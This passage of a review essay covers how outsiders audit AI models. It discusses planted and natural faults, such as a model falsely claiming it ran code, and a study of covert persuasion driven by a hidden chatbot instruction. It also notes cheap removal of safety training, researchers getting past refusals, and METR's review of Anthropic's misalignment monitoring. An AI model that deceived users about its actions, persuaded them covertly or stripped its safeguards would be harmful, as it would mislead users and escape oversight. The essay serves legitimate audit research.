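where $e(M_p)$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a fraction $p$ of the weights open to training, and $e(M_1)$ is the same after training all of them. They also tried this on a fault that nobody had planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes says that it has run code when it has not, though other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that set this off. With 5% of the weights open to training, $R$ was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the same search had not found.

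An auditor using this method does not need to find the trigger, but she still has to name the behaviour she suspects. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. It may not require access to the weights. OpenAI and the training service Tinker already offer fine-tuning through an API, and Kane and colleagues suggest that such services could be modified to run the test.

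### Planted faults and natural ones

Training a model narrowly on one fault can change it in other ways, which may make the fault easier or harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined this in *How to train your model organism* by training versions of Llama to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, aggressive treatment for the young and low doses for Asian patients. They then audited 163 versions in which the bias had taken hold. White-box tools helped to uncover the racial bias, but one of these tools, steering towards honesty, lowered the auditor's average score for the age bias by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5.

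The auditor did better with queries alone when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (correlation 0.79). Models that had kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about the racial bias, both in their written reasoning and in their internal activity. Experiments on models damaged by their training may therefore be a poor guide to which tools would work on commercial models.

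Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied models without planted faults. They gave the models prompts drawn mostly from real conversations, took 30 replies to each and looked for odd behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. They found a cause by changing the prompt and counting the errors, which anyone with API access could do. Such methods can mislead, as Casper and colleagues say, but repeated trials that change one thing at a time make this much less likely.

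Karvonen and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the behaviour. Three tools that read the audited model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, did not improve its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' reports usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them.

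This makes it harder to blame the weak results in *AuditBench* entirely on its investigator, Haiku 4.5, since Opus 4.8 is a much stronger model. But predicting the effect of a known change is a different task from finding an unknown fault. The researchers also excluded tools that alter a model's activity, because using them comes close to running the experiment whose result Claude had to predict.

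How much access helps probably depends on the fault. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that data and computing power matter more than access in traditional fairness audits, while access matters more for detecting manipulation and lies. They find diminishing returns to access, and say an auditor can partly substitute one resource for another. These findings fit the studies of bias against Muslims, which depended on sending enough well-chosen prompts and counting the replies.

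### Clinical models audited by queries alone

One of the most successful black-box audits with planted faults examined clinical prediction models, not language models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used records from a trial with 19,435 stroke patients to build eight models. Some predicted death within six months, and the others predicted death or dependency at six months. Liu and Yang made three flawed copies of each model. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The underestimation was large enough to lower a prediction of 50% to 27%.

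GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each without knowing which were flawed. It could only write code to send invented patients to a model and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and in 68 of those it listed the flaw first. The three failures were all on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, but they had designed it for those three kinds of flaw and given it a list of known risk factors.

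The experiment also measured false alarms, which *AuditBench* could not do because all 56 of its models had a planted fault. Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the clean models. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, but about 15% of all the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. An investigator that makes ten guesses about every language model would presumably also report faults in many sound ones.

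The blinded test provides very little evidence about the value of weights, because Liu and Yang gave Astra the weights of only two models, both clean. They could compare how well it described a model with and without weights, but not how well it found flaws. The descriptions were almost equally accurate, accounting for 95.1% of the variation in predictions with the weights and 94.7% without.

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that provides better evidence. Liu and Yang planted patterns in small networks trained on simulated patients. When Astra could run calculations, it recovered the pattern in all 39 runs, 27 with the weights and 12 with only the predictions. One network underestimated the risk for women farmers over 65 because the simulated records had missed many of their deaths, and Astra identified this group too. When Astra had to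 read the weights without running calculations, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights, about one 20-millionth of the number in Llama 3.3.

These results show that a capable AI can design a good series of tests for itself and does not always need to see inside the model, but not that queries are enough for language models. The stroke models took only 25 inputs, 21 of them yes-or-no, and each underestimated group contained at least 6% of the patients, so a hundred patients drawn at random would include at least one from a given group more than 99% of the time. A hidden behaviour in a chatbot may be set off only by one law, politician or employer that a hundred ordinary prompts never mention. Astra also knew which three kinds of problem to look for, whereas the investigator in *AuditBench* had to work out what kind of fault it had to find.

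The stroke models also differed from language models in their output. Each query returned an exact risk, so Astra could detect a small change by comparing two numbers. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the probability of a chosen word, so even the "black-box" audit of the stroke models gave Astra information that most chatbots don't provide.

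## Effects on users: persuasion experiments and records of use

An audit can show that a chatbot flatters its users or argues for a policy. Whether this harms anyone also depends on who talks to the chatbot, what they bring up and how they react. Researchers can study people's reactions using any model that returns text. They usually need records of ordinary use to find out how many people are harmed, and companies hold most of those records.

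### Persuasion experiments with closed models

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared six closed models with human persuaders in text conversations about British politics. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a person or a model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something else. Relative to that group, the models moved agreement by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 4.7 for ordinary crowd workers.

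In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

The researchers also found a likely reason for the models' advantage. The models wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Experiments of this kind do not require looking inside the models, because researchers only need to control the length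 and timing of the replies.

Five to ten months later, the models' effect on the people who answered again had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### What training the models added

An API is less useful for finding out why one model persuades better than another. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four American companies and found Claude models the most persuasive. But these companies train their models in different, mostly secret ways, so the ranking does not show what makes a model persuasive.

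An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), used experiments with 76,977 people to test whether larger models are more persuasive. The researchers took open models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights and gave them all the same later training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in the computation used for the first stage of training added about 1.8 points of persuasion. Among models that had received their later training from their own developers, most of them closed, the estimate was 0.3 points, with a margin of error from −1.2 to 1.9, so commercial models alone would have left the question open. The comparison of open models is imperfect because they came from two developers, Alibaba and Meta, which had used different text in the first stage.

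The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, a bigger difference than the researchers would expect from a tenfold increase in computation. They attribute the difference to later training, but only OpenAI knows what it changed between the two versions.

The researchers also tried two ways of making Llama 3.1 more persuasive. Retraining it on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations made no detectable difference. They then had a second model choose, from at least 12 possible replies, the one most likely to change the user's mind. This added 2.3 points on average and made the version of Llama with 8 billion weights about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o.

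The successful method did not require access to weights. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to train a version of GPT-4o to choose the replies, and the method also worked on closed models, though it added only about 0.6 points. Open weights mainly helped the researchers separate causes, so a political campaign that cared only about results could have used an API.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

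All these experiments recruited people to talk to a model that was openly trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chat service that offered DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in three American states. After giving users four weeks to get used to the service, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

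In one group, the model had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The argument had to be brief, and the model could make it at most once per conversation and only when the subject was relevant. The other two groups used the service without this instruction, and at the end one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

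Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point shift could easily be chance, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. A more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

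Because Velez and colleagues ran the service, they could check its records for the reason. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page, and the share had risen to 60% by the end. Even so, the model had raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

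Rarity does not fully explain the weak effect. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation containing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If it affected people only through such conversations, its average effect on those who had one because of it was

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is weaker than a debate. The sentences about basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in an open one.

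The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers changed only the instructions and kept them restrained. Other design choices made persuasion easier, since the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views. The covert group rated the service as slightly more biased than the control group did and was less willing to recommend it.

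DeepSeek V3.2 is an open-weight model, but Velez and colleagues did not need its weights. They suggest that auditors could detect covert persuasion from a chatbot's replies. If 3.4% of ordinary conversations mentioned basic income, a sample of 100 would include at least one mention about 97% of the time. An auditor would still have to notice the pattern, and a company could avoid discovery by applying the instruction only to selected users.

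How much commercial chatbots could sway an election also depends on how often people discuss politics with them. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. On Velez and colleagues' own service, 0.74% of 202,521 conversations were about the 2026 midterm elections. The figures are close, which makes Anthropic's more plausible. But the service's users were paid volunteers who were more politically engaged than most voters. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its count, either.

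### OpenAI's count of users in distress

Some harms are too rare or too dangerous to produce in an experiment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of users show signs of severe distress or unhealthy attachment. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported.

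| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.03% |

The calculation for suicidal planning, for example, is $800{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0015 = 1{,}200{,}000$. Platformer published the same conversions at the time. The rows cannot be added because some people show more than one kind of sign.

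To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review the guides, and used a detection system to find the conversations in real traffic. It warned that the numbers might change significantly as its methods improved, and that a system sensitive enough to be useful would also flag people who were not in danger.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 700 in a million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system finds 90% of them, or 630. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, that adds about 1,000 people. The company would then report a rate of about 0.16%, more than twice the true rate, and most of the system's flags would be wrong. OpenAI may well have corrected for such errors, but its announcement does not include the error rates a reader would need to check.

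The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT made people suicidal. Some people would have been suicidal whether or not they used it, and some may have turned to it for help.

No outsider could have produced these figures from the model's weights or through an API, since neither reveals what other people write to ChatGPT. With little other data available, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies OpenAI's 0.15% to every company's users to estimate how many Americans have such conversations with any chatbot. Those users numbered about 243 million Americans a week by December 2025, which gives an estimate of about 365,000 people a week. But OpenAI's share of users had fallen from about 80% to 60% in two years, so the estimate depends increasingly on whether other companies' users resemble OpenAI's.

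### A company measuring itself

Steven Adler, who had led safety projects at OpenAI, wanted companies to disclose more but doubted that their disclosures would be balanced. In a passage quoted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, he wrote that companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Raicu points out that OpenAI used its subtitle to announce that its latest update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in these conversations by 65–80%.

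Adler's criticism applies more to the claimed improvement than to the table. OpenAI gains little by announcing that more than a million of its users a week may be planning suicide. The improvement makes the company look better, and OpenAI wrote the definition of a satisfactory reply. Clinicians it recruited also preferred the new model, but they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Staff can read only a fraction of what users write. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up.

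Outsiders can test how a product responds. In October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT for Teens had failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The same month, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that a warning system for parents had not worked. Such failures are worth exposing even if nobody knows how many teenagers they affected. The public, however, had to rely on a report from OpenAI itself for information on how teenagers use ChatGPT.

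Surveys provide a rough check on some company figures. Anthropic has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are for purposes such as emotional support, advice and companionship. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* reports that 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults said they had used language models for mental health. Both figures can be right, because the first counts conversations and the second counts people, including anyone who used a model this way only once.

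Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. In one survey of American teenagers, 13% said they used generative AI for emotional support, while in another survey, 52% said they regularly used AI for companionship. Surveys can reach people who would never share their chats, but they rely on those people to remember accurately and answer honestly, and someone with a delusion may not recognise it as one.

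Other company statistics are harder to check. OpenAI said that by May 2025 ChatGPT was spreading more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), an independent study that shares its title with one by OpenAI, examines chat histories from volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The histories can show what the volunteers used ChatGPT for, but not how fast the number of users was growing. Academics can apply to study part of the collection, which makes the study's findings easier to check than OpenAI's. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes a similar problem in research on social media, where researchers cannot independently check the data companies give them.

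### Chats that users hand over

*WildChat* (2024), the best-known public collection of chats, gathered a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their chats collected. A later version has 4.8 million. The French government runs a similar service, which had attracted more than 300,000 visitors by February 2026, according to *compar:IA* (2026).

WildChat's users are probably unusual. The service required no account and did not have ChatGPT's usual limits on use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that it may have attracted people with less money, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who were testing what prohibited material they could get. Someone who is suicidal may also be less likely to confide in a service that publishes its chats. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address, so one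 person may be counted as several, or several people as one.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which the researchers cannot release, and repeats the analysis on WildChat so that others can check the WildChat results. But the two services have different users, and WildChat contains huge, irregular spikes in use later in its record.

Researchers can also ask people to donate chat histories from their ordinary accounts. These conversations are more natural than WildChat's because people had them before anyone mentioned a study. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses the four-country collection, which contains 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people, to study how much chats reveal about users' health. But most people decline to donate. In the study behind *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), only 767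 of 2,884 eligible people completed the work and donated their histories, and all were experienced online survey workers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) required at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excluded occasional users.

Donated chats can mislead research on distress if unhappy people are more willing to donate. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their chats from Character.AI, a companion service, with participants who did not. Single people and those who disclosed more about themselves to the chatbot were more likely to donate, and people with higher well-being were less likely. Counting the sad conversations in such a collection would therefore probably exaggerate how common they are. The researchers adjusted for these differences statistically, but they could use only what they had measured about both groups.

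### Records of people who came to harm

Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, first studied chatbots as substitutes for therapists by sending them invented messages. The commercial chatbots in that test responded appropriately to suicidal messages about 80% of the time. According to *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), Moore then decided that simulations were not enough and began to collect real conversations.

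*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them. Many of these people came through a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. Conversations continued more than twice as long, on average, after messages in which either side expressed romantic interest. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm in response to about 56% of these, but encouraged or assisted it in response to about 10%.

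These are serious failures, but the sample cannot show how often they happen, because every participant had reported harm. It also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether chatbots claim sentience less often to people who stay well.

The study also shows that automated counts can include many false alarms. Moore and colleagues used Google's Gemini to label the messages and then reread the most sensitive ones. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages that Gemini had marked as suicidal, and 82 of 133 that it had marked as expressing violent thoughts. The proportion of false alarms would probably be higher among ordinary users, who express such thoughts far less often.

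Larger collections have the same bias, because their reports come from people who have already connected the illness with the chatbot. The Human Line Project, the support group that helped Moore and colleagues, has gathered almost 450 stories, and its founder says only about 5% began with someone seeking therapy. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 survey reports of harm, of which only 5.9% mentioned earlier psychosis.

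Hospital records depend less on who volunteers. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. But hospital records omit people who never saw a doctor, as well as patients whose doctor didn't ask about chatbots or didn't write down the answer.

Court cases can reveal conversations that no survey would reach. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that included allegations of addiction, delusions and suicide. These cases overrepresent deaths and other severe harms, as well as people who found a lawyer, and each side chooses the messages that help it. Lawsuits can also lead to searches of broader records. In the copyright case against OpenAI, the company's expert searched 20 million conversations for copied text. A court could find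 a similar search relevant to a case about psychological harm, though the company's opponents would want to choose some of the search terms.

### What experiments, records and weights can each show

Usage logs record how people actually behave but do not by themselves show causes, as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out. Lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer, or long conversations may make people lonelier. Randomised trials can separate the two, but outsiders can seldom run one large enough to study rare harms. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial the size of Velez and colleagues' would include about two such people. Low enrolment is also a problem. Velez and colleagues enrolled fewer than one in 1,000 of the voters they invited.

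A company could compare much larger groups. If OpenAI gave a new version of its model to a random 1% of 800 million users, it could expect about 5,600 people in that group to show such signs each week. It could then see whether they fared better or worse than similar people using the old version. An outside researcher studying rare harms would learn far more from that comparison than from the weights of either version.

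Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. These records would include borderline cases that could reveal early warning signs. Public release would be much harder to justify, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, families and crimes. However, *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) lists a lack of public information and data among the reasons governments were slow to act on social media.

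Weights would still help answer some questions about distress. Moore and colleagues attribute 81% of the chats they studied to GPT-4o. With its weights, a researcher could return to the point where a user first described a delusion, generate a thousand replies, count how many encouraged it, and then repeat the test on another model. She can do something similar through OpenAI's API until the remaining versions of GPT-4o shut down in January 2027, but those versions may not match the one in ChatGPT. Neither method could show what the user would have written after a different reply.

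## Access between a public API and full release

OpenAI could let researchers keep testing GPT-4o after January 2027 by publishing its weights. The usual objection is that a company cannot take weights back once people have copied them. Several proposals therefore aim to let outsiders study a closed model more closely than the public can, while the company keeps the weights.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

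A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, cut off anyone who abuses it, repair its safeguards and withdraw it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a developer loses all these powers over any copy that others have downloaded. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open weights come with "no undo button", and they doubt that licences can make up for this. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly still used in Chinese military work.

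Removing safeguards is also cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. A developer's tests before release therefore reveal little about the versions that other people will make. Other researchers have removed the same kind of training from closed models through a company's fine-tuning API, but the company can detect a customer who does this and close the account.

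This argument is mostly about people who want to make weapons or break into computers, but part of it applies to bias too. If OpenAI found that one of its closed models judged speakers of African American English unfairly, it could correct the model for every user at once. Tse and colleagues, who defend open weights, accept that a fix to a released model reaches only the developers who choose to install it, and that a bias in a popular open model can spread to the many products built on it.

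Toh and Jain want open weights for models too weak to do much damage, more controls on stronger ones, and access to the most capable only for vetted organisations. Many of the most capable models run the popular chatbots that researchers studying harm most need to examine. Toh and Jain would require access for auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults), but a sociologist who wants to count stereotypes may be neither.

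Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary APIs rule out some research on a model's internals, and that other scientists cannot independently repeat work on a model they cannot run. Testers who have the weights can also attack a model with the same tools that criminals would use, which makes their tests more realistic. Still, Tse and colleagues acknowledge that releasing a model's weights cannot be undone, whereas a developer who withholds them can release them later.

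That is a good reason to wait when the risks are unclear, but waiting can cause a permanent loss. After a company retires a closed model that the public has been using, outsiders can study it only if the company has kept the weights and lets someone run them. The case for secrecy also weakens as a model ages. GPT-3 could hardly help a criminal who can already download much stronger models, so OpenAI would risk little by publishing its weights now, and researchers could repeat the early experiments on bias.

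The risks of releasing weights are harder to judge for new models. Toh and Jain note that in 2024 a US government agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, though it advised the government to prepare to act. Models have become far more capable since then, so that finding may not apply to the strongest ones.

### An API built for researchers

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what researchers would need from a closed model if they could not have its weights. They reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers. They found that researchers had dropped some projects for lack of access, and often could not explain their results because companies had told them too little about a model's design or training. But for many tests of a model's abilities and safety, sampling replies was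 enough, preferably after fine-tuning the model for the purpose.

Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies offer a "research API" with features that current APIs lack. The table pairs these features with questions about harm that they could help answer.

| What the research API would provide | A question it could help answer |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities, and control over how the program picks tokens | Does a speaker's dialect change the chance that the model calls her lazy? |
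| Versions that stay available after newer models arrive | Did a chatbot's political opinions change because the company replaced the model? |
| Fine-tuning | Does the model have a bad habit that a little training brings into the open? |
| Families of models that differ in one respect, such as size or later training | Did later training reduce a bias or only hide it? |
| Information about training | Could a particular source of text have taught the model the bias? |

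None of this needs new technology, and OpenAI has offered some of it before. Fixed versions are more expensive because keeping an old model running takes up processors that a newer one could use, but a company could store retired weights and load them when a researcher books time. If OpenAI and Google now withhold token probabilities because they fear competitors, they could release the probabilities only to identified researchers and log their requests.

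Access would go at least to "sufficiently trusted researchers, working on sufficiently relevant projects", so somebody would have to decide which researchers to trust and which projects are relevant. The API would suit research on bias and memorised books, but would help much less with research on users in distress. Bucknall and Trager's list of the kinds of access researchers use includes sampling, fine-tuning, a model's internals and information about its training, but not records of what the public writes to it.

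### Remote experiments and secure rooms

A company can also let researchers experiment on a model's internals without giving them a copy of the model. The researcher writes a program specifying which parts of the network to read or change. The company's server runs the model with that program attached and returns the results. Researchers could then test whether a closed model's prejudice against a dialect depends on particular internal activity.

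This protects the weights better than handing them over, but detailed readings might still reveal how the company designed the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest making accounts temporary, recording every operation, and limiting access to what the task requires. They also discuss secure enclaves, which are sealed parts of a computer that can process confidential data without exposing it, and zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a claim about data without revealing the data. Both would probably need to become more efficient before companies could rely on them at scale. The benefit is also uncertain, because tools that read a model's internals added little in the tests with planted faults.

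Documents need a different kind of protection. Other industries already let screened and escorted outsiders read confidential documents on a company's premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing some material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the company cannot share directly.

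An auditor in such a room could check OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. She would need the company's guidelines for what counts as a sign, the error rates of its detection system and a sample of the conversations. None of this would have to leave the building. She could also look for the source of a bias in the training text or in the instructions to human raters. However, readers would have to trust her account, because she could not publish the documents behind it.

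### Company programmes and permission to test

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, describes what OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection offered researchers in 2024. Some subsidised use of their APIs. Some also invited outside experts to test models before release, mostly on risks that the company considered important. Since the developers chose whom to admit, they could favour projects that matched their priorities or threatened their business less.

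Even researchers who were given access often could not use a model without its filters or compare it with the version from before later training. The developers shared nothing about usage trends for their products, and the leading ones gave no access to training data. Harrington and Vermeulen wanted policymakers to create an access programme run through an independent intermediary, so that companies would no longer choose the researchers.

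Subsidies let a researcher afford more replies, but they do not change what the API returns.

Many researchers do not need an invitation because they can open an ordinary account, but they may need protection from the company. Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and seven colleagues argued for such protection in a 2024 post published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited testing that exposes weak safeguards. A company could suspend a researcher's account or sue, and researchers often had no formal way to appeal a suspension. Such rules deter honest researchers more than malicious users, who are willing to ignore them.

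Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue people who tested its models in good faith and reported faults responsibly, and a technical safe harbour would commit it not to suspend their accounts or otherwise block the research. Both would cover tests that made a model produce output the company's terms forbid. Ahmed and colleagues ran tests of this kind in their study of memorised books, because they had to get past refusals by Claude and GPT-4.1.

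The legal danger was real. In its dispute with *The New York Times*, OpenAI had alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. But OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Whether a study of religious stereotypes counts as safety research is debatable.

A large advantage of a safe harbour over the other arrangements is that nobody has to select the researchers beforehand. A student, a journalist or a small charity could qualify by behaving responsibly, and any dispute about their conduct would come afterwards. Longpre and colleagues concede that companies may find it hard to tell honest testers from attackers and may need to review some of them in advance. Researchers would see only the same text as any other customer, but that is enough for many studies of bias, copying and censorship.

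### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic has recently given much more than API credits to METR, an outside non-profit organisation that evaluates whether advanced models could cause catastrophes. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR reached some conclusions that readers could not have reached from the company's public documents.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risks of its models acting on unintended aims, automating AI research, and helping with chemical and biological weapons. The company published a redacted version and showed METR the internal one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from unintended aims was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called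 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. These examples were in documents, so access to the weights could not have replaced them.

For that review, which METR published on 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication. It did neither, and they say its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect their conclusions. If Anthropic had blocked publication, the public might never have heard of the review.

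On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six people from METR nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace, according to the Japanese news report 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The company gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

METR had "extensive other non-public data" for its next assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. This is evidence that METR can use its access to disagree with the company.

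Readers could check little of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could freely state its main conclusions and list the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts outside the company might have read it differently, but they could not see it.

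In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on such private judgements. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers would normally develop such methods by publishing their evidence and criticising each other's work, which they cannot do if most of the evidence stays secret.

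In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, answers "No." SE Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. These are serious weaknesses in an auditor. But SE Gyges wrote before METR published its autumn reviews, and the finding about the early warning threshold shows that a chosen evaluator can still reach an unwelcome conclusion.

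### What European rules promise

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, along with information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", and the Code does not specify what any of these requires. In January 2026, they proposed a level of access for each phrase.

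| Proposed level | Access to the model | Information | Phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | The state of the art | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A very large advance, or a release decision that depends on the tests |

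These levels are a nonbinding proposal. If Charnock and colleagues have read the Code correctly, a company could sometimes comply by letting evaluators send prompts and read replies, without giving them token probabilities or much information.

Even black-box access can give researchers more than customers get. Charnock and colleagues would have it include versions of a model that do not refuse requests, and tests with the safety filters turned off. That would solve much of the credit assignment problem without the weights. But the Code is concerned with large-scale risks, and Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels for tests of dangerous abilities, so someone investigating political censorship might not qualify for this access.

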